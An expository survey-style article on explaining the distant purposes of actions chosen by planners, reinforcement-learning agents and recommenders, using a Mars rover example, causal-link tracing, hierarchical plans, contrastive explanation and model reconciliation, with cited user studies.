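# Explaining the Long-Term Objectives Behind Automated Plans and Recommendations

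## What it takes to explain a choice by its distant purpose

Automated planners, trained agents and recommender systems often choose an action to bring about an outcome much later. Explaining such a choice means showing a person how the action leads to that outcome. Research on the problem comes from automated planning, robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The people who want these explanations range from engineers who build the systems to students who receive advice from them.

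Suppose a Mars rover has enough time and battery charge today to take an easy photograph of a nearby outcrop. It sleeps instead, to save energy for drilling a rock sample next week. An operator (a person who supervises, approves or corrects an automated system's plans) notices that the photograph is missing and asks why.

The case is invented, but it stays close to practice. Since October 2023, a program called the Onboard Planner has scheduled the daily activities of NASA's Perseverance rover. Parjan and Gaines (2024) explain in *In OBP We Trust* that its first release saves energy by letting the rover sleep sooner when an activity ends early, which leaves more charge for later sols (Martian days). Operators can also set a "handover" charge, which one plan must leave in the battery for the next. Scientists do ask about missing observations. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance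 Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a talk on explanation in space missions whose title includes the question "why didn't I get my observation?"

The mission has a tool for that question, Crosscheck, which Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) describe in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*. The scheduler places activities one at a time, in order of priority, and never moves one that it has placed. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler on partial lists of activities, halving the range each time, until it finds the earliest point at which the missing activity no longer fits. It then identifies which constraints prevented the activity from being scheduled. For the skipped photograph, the answer might be that taking it would have drained the battery below the minimum state of charge, the lowest level it is allowed to reach. That answer is correct, and it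 is useful because it shows the operator which number to change. But it leaves out the rock sample, which is the mission objective here, meaning the outcome that the whole course of action serves rather than the effect of one step.

### Planned behaviour and learned behaviour

How hard it is to get from the constraint to the objective depends a good deal on how the system chooses. Some systems plan from a model that describes the possible states of the world, the available actions, and what each action requires, changes and costs. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) expresses this model as a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state and a cost. A plan is then a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from the initial state to a goal state, and its cost is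 the sum of the costs of its actions.

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives a small example in which two simulated rovers must send home rock data, soil data and an image. The planner finds a plan of twelve actions lasting about 53 time units. One rover samples a rock at time 5 and transmits the data at time 18. The model links the two steps because it lets a rover transmit only data that it has. Fox and colleagues think this gives planning an advantage in explanation. They quote the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that models should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that a model should describe what actions do and leave the choice among them to the planner. People who know rovers but not planning algorithms can read such a model, so an explanation can cite it.

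Perseverance's planner is a simplified member of this family. It schedules a given list of activities according to their priorities and constraints, rather than choosing activities itself to reach a goal.

The other family follows a learned policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. At each step the agent acts, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is just a number. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a high value, or Q-value. In the usual notation, which Saulières (2025) sets out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With discounting for delay, that comes to

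Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the expected (average) value, rₜ is the reward that arrives t steps later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

The rover's choice can depend heavily on the discount factor, γ. Suppose the photograph brings an immediate reward of 5, the rock sample brings 100 after fifty steps, and the battery allows only one of them. With γ = 0.99, the sample is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60, at the moment of choice, so the agent skips the photograph. With γ = 0.9, the sample is worth about 0.5, so the agent takes the photograph. The environment and rewards are the same in both cases, but the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it effectively looks, is different. An accurate explanation to the operator may therefore have to mention the horizon.

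There is a second difficulty with learned values. Q-learning, a standard training method, corrects its estimates after each step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

in which r is the reward just received, s′ the state just reached, a′ any action available there, and α the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Each estimate moves towards the reward at hand plus the discounted value of the best next action. Over many runs the reward for the sample therefore seeps backwards, step by step, into the values of the states that come before it. What reaches the moment of choice is a bare 60. A trickle of 0.6 per step that never ends would also add up to 60 at γ = 0.99, and nobody could tell the two apart from the number. (Reward decomposition, which splits a value into parts by kind of reward or time of arrival, is an attempt to keep that information.)

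The families overlap. Planners that deal with uncertain outcomes also produce policies, and some learned agents have a model of their world. In practice, explaining an action by its aim depends on whether the route from one to the other exists anywhere in readable form.

### Where explanations of single decisions run out

Many of the best-known methods in explainable AI were developed for systems that make one decision at a time, such as a classifier that labels an image. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an AAAI 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, contrasts these with sequential decision-making, in which an agent makes a series of related decisions over time to reach a goal or achieve the best total reward or cost. Each decision may depend on earlier decisions, current observations or projected future states. A single decision is trivially a sequence of length one,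 but the reverse does not hold, and methods made for single decisions lose something when researchers apply them to sequences.

The usual method in the short case is to highlight the inputs that most affected the decision. For an agent that plays a video game from the screen, a saliency map shades the parts of the picture that most influenced its choice. Saulières reproduces one for the game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the agent moves right and the map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills on the path to her right. The map doesn't show what the agent is trying to reach. A viewer will probably infer that it is after the pills, which may well be true, but the agent could be heading somewhere else and collecting the pills along the way.

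Baier and colleagues' central complaint is that such a method may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what follows. On the rover, a highlighting method would presumably pick out the battery reading and the clock. The operator already knew that the battery mattered, but she wanted to know what the charge would be used for.

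Some researchers have drawn the same maps for an agent's estimate of future reward as well as for its choice of action. These maps relate more closely to the future, since they show which parts of the current image raise or lower the total reward the agent expects. But they don't show which future event that reward would come from.

An explanation can just as easily be too general. Fox and colleagues warn against answering "why did you do that?" with "because it got me closer to the goal", which is worthless because it is true of nearly every step in a good plan. In their view, a person who asks for an explanation wants information that the system must have and the person lacks. In their example, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. An engineer who looks only at the afternoon load may see no reason for it. The planner acts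 early because the network must meet demand during the evening peak without overheating, and by then it will have no slack to change its configuration. "To meet demand" would be too vague an answer, and a list of the afternoon's readings would leave out the reason. A useful answer would identify the evening peak and explain why the switch could not wait.

Researchers have studied some of these kinds of answer more than others. In the literature up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 works on explaining a learned agent's action by the importance of its inputs, 31 on explaining it by expected outcomes, and only 13 on explaining a whole sequence of behaviour. The counts don't measure quality, but they suggest that researchers have worked less on the operator's question than on the easier, related one.

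Part of the reason is historical. Expert systems, the rule-based advisers of an earlier generation of AI, had to justify their advice to be adopted, and some did so by replaying their chain of reasoning. The modern field took much of its identity from a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a project that collects explainable-AI tools. Both Baier's group and Chakraborti's describe the programme's early focus as classification, but DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists two challenge areas, classifying events in multimedia data and learning decision policies for autonomous systems in simulated missions. The programme therefore covered sequential decisions too, even if many of the early advances were in classification. Meanwhile, planning researchers developed explainable planning as a separate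 field, with a workshop at their main conference, and explainable reinforcement learning became another. Baier and colleagues think the separation has been harmful. Their example is model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the user's mistaken picture of the task. It is popular in planning, but hardly anyone has applied it to learned agents, though nothing in principle prevents this.

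### What there is to explain, and who is asking

"Why did the rover skip the photograph?" has several true answers, because there are several things to explain. Baier and colleagues distinguish the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm that produced the decisions, and the environment in which the agent acts. An answer about the sequence would be that the rover is keeping charge for next week's sample. An answer about the algorithm would be that the scheduler fills the day in order of priority and had no room left when it reached the photograph. An answer about the environment might be that it was too cold. The rover has to heat some instruments before use, and Agrawal and colleagues note that this takes longer at colder times of day, so an activity that seems to need little energy may need a lot in the morning. A given person usually wants only one of these answers.

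Which explanation a person needs depends on their job. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish algorithm designers, domain designers and end users. The algorithm designer wants to see the search itself, while the domain designer, who wrote the model, wants to know whether it is right. Both are developers in a loose sense, though they may share no expertise. End users, on this account, mostly care about explanations drawn from the model of the task, whatever algorithm produced the plan.

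"End user" still covers both operators and recipients of recommendations. An operator can change the plan, so a good explanation shows her what she could change and what she would give up by doing so. A recipient can usually only accept or reject the recommendation, and has to live with the result. Saulières describes a system by Dodson and colleagues that advises students on their courses. It explains that taking course x now will let the student take y and z later. The student needs to know which later courses the advice makes possible and whether she wants them, and has little use for details of the algorithm.

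*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) gives the most demanding account of what an operator might need. It defines explainable agency as an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. In one example, a military robot abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another, and its commander wants a justification. Langley and colleagues require four abilities of such an agent. It must explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered and the results it expected from each. It must report what it did, in as much detail as the listener needs, and relate those actions to its goals. It must explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. Finally, it must give all these explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

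In practice, meeting these requirements means the agent must keep records. Langley and colleagues want it to have an episodic memory that stores the options it weighed, its reasons for choosing among them, and the anomalies that made it revise the plan. Without such a record, an agent can still produce a plausible reason after the fact, but it is much harder to produce a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually led to the decision. In 2017 they knew of no system that met all four requirements. They also proposed testing whether people who have heard the explanations can predict what the agent will do in a new situation, in addition to asking whether they liked the answers.

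A choice is hard to explain when its purpose is distant, and the purpose of a recommendation can be as distant as that of a rover's action. Langley and colleagues treat recommender systems as the easier case because those systems explain individual choices as they come up. That seems right for a system that suggests a film for tonight, but it is less convincing for the course adviser, whose single suggestion makes sense only as the first step toward a degree.

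The distance between an action and its aim makes the action hard to explain in several ways. Many steps may lie between the two, as in the electricity network, so nobody can see the link by looking at the action alone. One action may serve several aims. An early nap on Mars saves charge for every later activity that uses the battery, so naming the rock sample gives only part of the reason. The aim may also be missing from the system's model, as it would be if the operators had turned next week's sample into a handover charge and given the planner only that number. Finally, plans change during execution, so the reason for an action in the morning may no longer hold by the time someone asks about it. On Perseverance, plans change an average of 16 times a day, as Chien reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* (2026).

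## Tracing an action through the plan to the goal it serves

When a system plans from a model, the plan already contains the connection between an action and its goal, although a printed list of steps doesn't show it. A causal link connects two steps when the earlier one creates a condition that the later one needs. A program can explain what an action is for by following these links forward from the action to a goal.

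### The links in a six-step plan

Suppose the rover receives a plan with two goals: to have a rock sample on board and to be parked at a ridge where next week's work begins.

| Step | Needs | Brings about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recharge | nothing | battery charged |
| 2. Heat the arm | battery charged | arm warm |
| 3. Drill | battery charged; rover at the outcrop | core in the tube |
| 4. Seal | core in the tube | tube sealed |
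| 5. Store | tube sealed | sample on board (a goal) |
| 6. Drive | battery charged | rover at the ridge (a goal) and no longer at the outcrop |

In this simplified model one recharge lasts for the whole plan. The drill also works with a cold arm, but then it uses 50 units of energy rather than 20. Heating the arm uses 10.

To find the links, a program searches backwards from each entry under "Needs" and each goal for the latest step that made it true, and checks that nothing has undone it since. If no step made it true, it must have held at the start. For example, drilling needs a charged battery and step 1 charges it, so a link runs from recharging to drilling. The search gives eight links in all. Three run from recharging to heating, drilling and driving. One runs from the starting state to drilling, because the rover is already at the outcrop. The others run from drilling to sealing, from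 sealing to storing, from storing to the sample goal and from driving to the ridge goal.

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992) formalized this idea in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*. They call each link a validation and write it as ⟨E, s, C, d⟩, meaning that effect E of the source step s satisfies condition C of the destination step d. The link from recharging to drilling is ⟨battery charged, recharge, battery charged, drill⟩. The set of all links is the plan's validation structure. A planner can record it while building the plan, or a program can work it out afterwards.

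The links from "seal" lead to storing and then to the sample on board. The links from "recharge" lead to both goals, through drilling to the sample and through driving to the ridge. An operator who was told only that recharging serves the sample goal might cancel that goal, delete the recharge as well, and leave the rover without enough charge to drive.

The links also explain some of the order. The rover must be at the outcrop to drill, so it can't drive away until the drilling is over. But this model allows the rover to drive away before it seals the tube, so that part of the order is arbitrary, and an operator who asks about it should be told so.

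Heating the arm uses charge from step 1, but no later step needs a warm arm, so no chain of links runs from the heating to a goal. This is a fault under Kambhampati and Hendler's definition of a consistent plan, which requires that every condition and goal have a supporting link, that no intervening step break a link, and that every link lead to a goal, directly or through other links. The link from recharging to heating fails the last requirement, which makes it "unnecessary" in their terms. If a program removed the heating for that reason, the plan would still reach its goals, but it would use 20 more units of energy, which the definition doesn't take into account.

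### From plan repair to a "why" button

Kambhampati and Hendler called the validation structure an explanation, but they meant it for a program. Their system, PRIAR, adapts old plans to new problems and uses the links to determine which parts it can keep. If someone removes a goal, for instance, the links that served only that goal become unnecessary. In tests on block-stacking problems, adapting a plan reduced the computation needed by up to one or two orders of magnitude compared with planning from scratch.

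Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues at Ulm University later used the same kind of information to explain plans to people. In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (2012), they wrote the facts about a plan as logical formulas and built each explanation as a proof from them. In their first experiments, a prototype could find such proofs quickly enough for live use. The explanations are provably correct with respect to the planning system that produced the plan. This is a strong guarantee against invented reasons, since every step in the answer is also in the plan. But an explanation can still be wrong about the world if the planner's model is wrong, for example if it lists an empty battery as charged.

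*A Planning-Based Assistance System for Setting Up a Home Theater* (Bercher, Richter and colleagues, 2015) describes a working system that plans how to connect a television, a Blu-ray player, a satellite receiver and an audio/video receiver, then shows the user one cable at a time. Beside each instruction is a menu with the question "Why should I do this?" When a user selects it, the system finds a chain of proof steps from the instruction to its purpose and translates the chain into a sentence. In one case, the answer is that the cable will carry audio from the satellite receiver to the audio/video receiver, which is one of the user's goals for the finished set-up.

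The same menu lets users report a broken cable. The system then marks the cable as unusable and repairs the plan, so users can correct at least one kind of mistake in the model. Bercher and colleagues also ordered the instructions with people in mind, since many orders would have worked but some seem more natural than others. In an earlier evaluation, most test subjects liked the system, particularly its pictures of the devices and the highlighted ports. This is good evidence for the instructions, but little evidence about whether the "why" answers helped.

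### Answers at several levels

"To have a sealed tube ready for storage" is a correct answer to "why seal the tube?", but it is a narrow one. Hierarchical planning offers broader answers. A hierarchical planner starts with a general task and divides it into smaller ones, using recipes that people have written in advance, until it reaches actions that the agent can carry out directly. The result is a tree, and for the rover it might look like this:

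- Collect a sample
  - Get ready: recharge, heat the arm
  - Take a core: drill, seal
  - Store
- Move to the ridge: drive

Moving up the tree from "seal" gives two reasons for the action, first "to take a core" and then "to collect a sample". An engineer watching the arm may want the first reason, while a scientist who has just joined the call probably wants the second.

The tree can also reduce the number of links a person has to consider. Kambhampati and Hendler work upwards from the individual actions, computing which of each task's effects matter outside it and dropping any link that begins and ends within the task. In the rover's plan, four of the eight links lie inside "collect a sample". The other four remain at the top level: the rover starts at the outcrop, sample collection delivers the sample, the recharge supplies power for the drive, and the drive brings the rover to the ridge.

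That third link shows why the tree can't replace the links. Recharging has only one parent in the tree, "get ready", so tracing upward from it leads to the sample but not to the drive. The link to the drive crosses between branches and shows that recharging serves the drive too.

The reverse is true of heating. The links showed no purpose for it, but the tree shows that it is part of getting ready to collect a sample. This explanation is limited by what the recipe contains, however. Whoever wrote the recipe presumably knew that a warm arm saves energy, but the tree includes the instruction without the reason. The recipe is advice, in the sense of the maxim that Fox and colleagues quote, and an explanation drawn from it can only repeat that advice.

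Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, tested whether people follow explanations better when the details are grouped under a broader heading. Participants recruited online each played a person trapped in an office building after an earthquake, while a robot tried to guide them out. The earthquake had changed the building in ways the trapped person didn't know about, so the robot's route sometimes looked wrong. The robot's explanations described what had changed.

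The hierarchical method sorted 13 detailed changes under five headings. "Power cut", for example, covered a door that had locked and a lift that had stopped working. The robot began with the heading and gave details only until the person could understand its action. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama compared this with two methods that gave the details without headings. One spread them over the course of the plan, and the other presented them in an order meant to build understanding gradually.

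After each explanation, participants worked out the robot's next action, wrote down what they thought the robot intended, and judged whether its behaviour matched their expectations. The experimenters had inserted some random actions to keep participants alert. Of the 68 people recruited, 54 passed the quality checks.

| | Hierarchical | Spread over the plan | Gradual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.4% | 86.6% | 77.5% |
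| Actions flagged as questionable (true number: 3 of 36) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Explanations per scenario | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Participants also reported the lowest mental demand and time pressure with the hierarchical method, and the paper describes the differences in workload as statistically significant.

These results favour grouping, but the hierarchical method gave fewer than half as many explanations as the others, so brevity alone might account for much of its advantage. It was compared only with two methods from Zakershahrak's own earlier work. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show how much any of the three methods helped. The meaning of "accuracy" is also unclear, because the paper presents it both as accuracy about the plan and as evidence that the method had learned how much detail people prefer.

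More importantly for tracing, the hierarchy grouped facts about the building, whereas a task tree groups the steps of a plan. The experiment therefore gives some support to starting with the broad point and adding detail as needed, but it didn't test whether people understand an action better when an explanation traces it to a goal.

### Putting the plan into words

Most operators don't read planning notation, so someone has to turn the plan into sentences. Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, in *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, built a system that does this for an underwater vehicle. One of its plans has 16 steps, in which the vehicle maps a structure, inspects a rock, turns a valve and returns to a safe position. A typical line reads "navigation auv wp0 wp10", followed by a duration. (AUV stands for autonomous underwater vehicle, and "wp" marks a waypoint.)

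The system splits such a line into the action, the vehicle, the two places and the times, and fits them into a sentence template. The operator reads that the vehicle has started moving from waypoint 0 to waypoint 10. When the action ends, the system sends another message confirming that the vehicle has arrived. If the action fails, the system describes the type of fault, its risk level and any details in words too.

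In one example, the vehicle sets off for waypoint 25 to turn a valve. The message to the operator gives the destination but leaves out the valve. The plan includes the causal link, since the vehicle has to be at waypoint 25 before it can turn the valve. The message could add "so that it can turn the valve there". Without such links, a verbalised plan is easier to read but explains little more than the original notation. Gavriilidis and colleagues report no user study and acknowledge that they still need to evaluate how well the explanations clarify the vehicle's decisions.

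Later in their example, the system detects a high-risk water leak. It cancels the valve job, tells the operator about the leak, and makes a new plan in which the vehicle surfaces for repairs before finishing its work. The operator learns what triggered the change but has to infer the purpose of the new steps. The model contains that purpose too, since it allows the vehicle to turn a valve only when its hardware is stable, and the repair restores that condition.

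### Explaining a change of plan from a log

A plan's links show what each step was for when the planner made the plan, but they can't by themselves explain why the agent later did something else. Baier and colleagues list how to explain such departures among the field's open questions, along with how to account for events the system's model didn't cover.

One approach is to log what the agent took to be true and what it was trying to do. This suits agents built on the belief-desire-intention model, in which "beliefs" are stored statements about the world, "desires" are long-term goals, and "intentions" are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a design by Harbers and colleagues that saves these states along with the agent's actions. When someone asks about an action, the program searches the log for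 the beliefs and goals behind it. The review gives the example of a boy who opens a window. An explanation could cite his belief that someone was outside or his goal of seeing who it was.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, apply the idea to a rover in a nuclear waste store. The rover takes radiation readings at a series of waypoints so that people can check the storage drums. In their example, the rover is on its way from waypoint A to waypoint B when it turns towards waypoint C, and an operator asks why.

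All sensor data in this architecture pass through a central component, which makes the decisions and keeps the information needed to explain them. The record would contain the sensor reading, the belief that the agent formed from it (an obstacle lies between A and B), and the change of plan that this belief triggered. The system can use this record to explain that its sensors indicate an obstacle on the way to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. It could also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, so that the operator can check the belief, which may be mistaken even if it is logged accurately.

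The answer explains why the rover didn't go to B, but not why it went to C. To understand that, the operator needs to know that the rover still has to take readings at the other waypoints, including C. She would probably also like to know whether it will come back to B. Luckcuck and colleagues mention two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that referred to a goal, though some behaviour was easier to explain by the conditions that allowed it. Explaining a change of plan seems to require both the goal and the conditions.

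The design would also handle questions about actions the rover hasn't taken. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the system would test the instruction without carrying it out, find that X is too close to a drum, and give that as the reason. In 2022 all of this was still a proposal, and building the architecture was the main future work.

Causal links could make such answers more precise. In Kambhampati and Hendler's theory, plan repair starts from the links that a change in the world has broken. Suppose an unusually cold night drains the sample-collecting rover's battery after it has stored the sample. The link from recharging to driving fails, but the links involved in collecting the sample are no longer needed because those steps are complete. A repaired plan adds another recharge before the drive. If the operator asks why the rover is charging again, the system could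 use the broken link to explain that the drive no longer had the power it relied on, and the new link to explain that this recharge will supply it. A log of sensor readings would provide evidence that the battery was low.

### What the links leave out

Tracing becomes harder as plans grow. Baier and colleagues note that a plan with hundreds or thousands of steps is hard to communicate, even if it is just a sequence. The number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a 500-step plan with at most four conditions per step has at most about 2,000 links. The number of chains can grow much faster. If a plan passes through 20 stages, with two ways from each stage to the next, more than a million chains lead from the first action to the goal. A program can find which goals an action supports without following every chain, but it has to choose which chain to show.

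The task tree gives some basis for choosing which links to mention. Kambhampati and Hendler treat links that first appear near the top of the tree as more important, because people usually write the recipes so that the planner settles important matters first. This ranking depends on how well the recipes are written. When an action such as a recharge supports every goal in a week-long plan, an answer that names them all is too general to help.

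A goal that the planner has dropped is a different matter altogether, as there is no action from which to trace it.

Some aims never reach the planner. A science team may want to find out whether a place was once habitable, but no action in the rover's model has that knowledge as its effect. The team decides that a core from a particular outcrop would help answer the question, and gives the planner the goal of having that core on board. The trace ends at the stored sample and does not include the team's scientific reason for wanting it.

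A task called "assess habitability" at the top of the tree, with a recipe that includes drilling, would only be a label. Tracing the drilling up the tree would lead to the right words, but if the first core showed that a second would add nothing, the planner could not tell that the second drilling had become pointless. For aims of this kind, an honest explanation has to include the team's own reasons, so somebody must write them down when setting the goal.

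Causal links don't fully explain actions chosen to save resources, even in short plans with clear goals. If two roads lead to the ridge, driving along either produces the same link to the same goal. The link explains why the rover drives, but not why it takes the longer road, which may have less sand and require less energy. The problem is clearer with heating the arm, because saving energy is the only reason to do it. The rover uses 30 units of energy to get the core with heating and 50 without it. Neither number is in any causal link, so the operator can see the point of the heating only by comparing the plan with one that leaves it out.

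## Comparing the chosen plan with the one the person expected

A person who asks why the rover heats its arm before drilling probably has an alternative in mind, such as drilling with the arm cold. Researchers call that alternative the foil, and a contrastive explanation compares it with what the system chose. The planner could make a second plan without the heating, and comparing the two plans would show how much energy the heating saves.

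People often leave the foil unstated, and the right answer depends on it. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, retell the story of Willie Sutton, who explained that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than shops, but not why he robbed anyone at all. "Why does the rover recharge?" is ambiguous in the same way because the operator may be asking why it recharges now rather than tonight, or why it recharges at all.

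### Planning again with the person's constraint

In Krarup and colleagues' method, the person picks a type of question and fills in the actions or times it concerns. The program turns the question into a constraint and adds it to the planning model, and the original planner solves the restricted model. The program then checks the new plan against the original model and shows the two plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences highlighted in colour. The person can ask a further question about either plan, so constraints can build up over a conversation.

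The planner needs no changes, because it receives another planning task. To force an action into the plan, for example, the program gives that action an extra effect, "this has been done", and adds that fact to the goals.

Suppose an operator looks at the rover's six-step plan and asks why it doesn't drive to the ridge before drilling. The constraint is that a drive to the ridge must come before the drilling. If the drive between the outcrop and the ridge uses 60 units of energy each way, and the small amounts for sealing and storing don't matter, the comparison looks like this:

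| Energy used | Original plan | Plan with the drive first |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the arm | 10 | 10 |
| Drill | 20 | 20 |
| Drive to the ridge | 60 | 120 (two trips) |
| Drive back to the outcrop | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 210 |

The operator's order uses 120 more units of energy, and she can see that the extra energy is for a return trip. But if she thought the rock at the ridge would do just as well, she can't learn from the comparison that the model allows drilling only at the outcrop.

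The method guarantees that both plans reach the same goals, because any plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original one. If the constraint makes a goal impossible, the planner returns no plan rather than one that drops a goal, so the method can't show which objective the person would have to give up.

In an example from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. In the original plan, which takes about 20 minutes, Jerry delivers both pallets. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second one, since he passes the shelf where it sits. If Tom loads it, the work takes about 23.5 minutes. The new timetable shows Jerry waiting at the neighbouring shelf for 11 minutes, but the user has to work out that he waits because the model allows only one robot at a shelf at a time.

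Sometimes the planner satisfies a constraint by adding an action that doesn't contribute to any goal. When a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan has him prepare it, but no robot then puts a pallet there. This shows how much worse the detour to shelf 4 makes the plan, but not whether a better plan could have used that shelf. Krarup and colleagues want to require the suggested action to contribute to a goal, though they point out that a person may have interests the stated goals leave out.

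### What people ask about plans

To find out which questions mattered, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 fitted one of seven types.

| The person asks why... | The planner must now... | Times asked |
|---|---|---|
| an action is in the plan | leave it out | 75 |
| the plan uses one action at a certain point and not another | use the other one there | 35 |
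| an action is missing | include it | 17 |
| one action comes before another | reverse their order | 10 |
| an action happens outside a time window | allow it only inside the window | 6 |
| an action happens at a certain time | move it earlier or later by at least a given amount | 6 |
| an action doesn't happen during a time window | do it during the window | 2 |

The participants knew the planning models well, so a newcomer might ask a different mix of questions, with more about how the task works.

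By far the most common question was why an action was in the plan at all. For many actions, the causal links from the previous section already explain this, sometimes better than a second plan would. If the operator asks why the rover recharges, the planner will find no plan without the recharge. She learns that the recharge is necessary, but causal links would also show her that the drill and the drive both need the power. A second plan is more useful for an action like heating the arm, which the rover could omit, though the plan would be worse in some way.

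In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the comparisons with highlighted differences and costs, while the other ten saw only the new plan next to the old one. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and the second 3.7. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 in the first group and 3 in the second.

The difference was statistically significant, although the very small p-value suggests that the test treated each person's several answers as independent. Both groups received plans built from their foils, so the study is stronger evidence for highlighting the differences and costs than for contrastive explanation in general. It also measured how well people felt they understood the plan but did not test their understanding. Some participants wanted more than a comparison. One hoped for an explanation "showing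 the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided".

### Correcting the person's picture of the task

Model reconciliation is meant to supply that logic. It assumes that a good plan looks wrong to someone who is mistaken about some of the facts. *RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, gives the formal definition from earlier work by Chakraborti and colleagues.

Let Mᴿ be the planner's model of the task and Mᴴ the person's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and it is infinite if the model doesn't allow one of the steps. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner has found a plan π* that is optimal in its own model, so C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ). The explanation is the smallest set of corrections, E, for which

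C(π*, Mᴴ + E) = C*(Mᴴ + E)

Each correction changes one detail of the person's model to match the planner's. After the corrections in E, the plan is also optimal in the person's model, even if the two models still differ in other ways.

Suppose two roads lead to the ridge. The rover plans to take the longer one, which uses 60 units, although the shorter one uses only 40. In the planner's model, a working front camera is a precondition for taking the short road, because the rover must steer between rocks there. The camera has failed. The operator knows this but not the precondition. She thinks the rover could heat its arm, drill and drive using 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 units, so the 90-unit plan seems to her to include a pointless detour.

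The explanation only needs to tell her that the short road requires a working front camera. The 70-unit plan then has an infinite cost in her model too, and the 90-unit plan has the lowest cost of those that remain. If she also believed that drilling used 25 units instead of 20, the explanation would not need to correct that error, because it adds 5 units to both plans and doesn't change which has the lower cost.

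People seem to find such explanations natural. In the earthquake experiment described in the previous section, the robot gave this kind of explanation when it told people what had changed in the building. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) summarises two other user studies, by Chakraborti and colleagues and by Zahedi and colleagues, which presented planning problems on maps. Participants understood the corrections and thought them necessary for explaining the plans. Maps probably suit the method because a blocked corridor is easy to describe and its effect on a route is easy to see. A wrong belief about how two pieces of equipment share power might be harder to correct in one sentence.

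### Answering only the alternative the person raised

The definition above requires the plan to beat every alternative in the person's corrected model, including ones that never occurred to her. If six shorter roads were each closed for a reason the operator hadn't heard, she would need six corrections, even if she had asked about only one road and one correction would answer her question.

Valmeekam and colleagues therefore define a minimally contrastive explanation as the smallest set of corrections after which every plan that fits the person's foil costs at least as much as the planner's best plan. The foil can be partial, such as a few actions in a certain order. Their system, RADAR-X, mostly uses a stricter test, in which the corrections must make the foil impossible. The person is in charge and may have good reasons to prefer a higher-cost plan, so the system doesn't try to dissuade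 her. It shows her the difference in cost and lets her insist on her alternative or ask for a fuller explanation.

In their example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, wants to send both small and big engines to a small fire, post about it on social media and then speak to the media. The planner's model doesn't allow both kinds of engine to be sent together. It also doesn't allow the chief to address the media after the post, because journalists will already have picked up the news. RADAR-X gives the minimal explanation, that the post rules out the address, which is enough to show that the foil as a whole can't work. But the chief may still believe that both kinds of engine can go, and would have to raise another foil to find out otherwise.

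A foil can also show that the person wants something she never told the planner. The chief may accept the correction and still want the big engines or the social media post. RADAR-X handles such preferences in a separate step after the explanation. It can propose the plan that keeps as much of the foil as possible, show the chief which actions conflict so that she can choose between them, or list the largest combinations that would work. If the two conflicts are the only ones, there are four such combinations, including the big engines with the post.

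This step matters because a correct explanation can still fail to address the person's concern. If someone hears why the big engines can't accompany the small ones and keeps asking for the big ones, they have probably understood the explanation but still want the big engines.

### Facts, arithmetic and the person's beliefs

The two approaches fail in different cases. If the operator asks why the rover doesn't take the short road, the constraint method forces the planner to use that road, and the planner finds no plan because the camera is broken. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to other work. Model reconciliation tells the operator which precondition she was missing.

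In the heated arm example, by contrast, the operator may know every fact in the planner's model, including the energy needed for heating, warm drilling and cold drilling, but not have added up the totals. Her model needs no corrections, so the smallest set of corrections is empty and she gets no explanation. The formal definition assumes that anyone with the right facts would find the best plan, which is unrealistic for a plan with dozens of steps. Comparing the totals, 30 units with heating and 50 without, would help her immediately.

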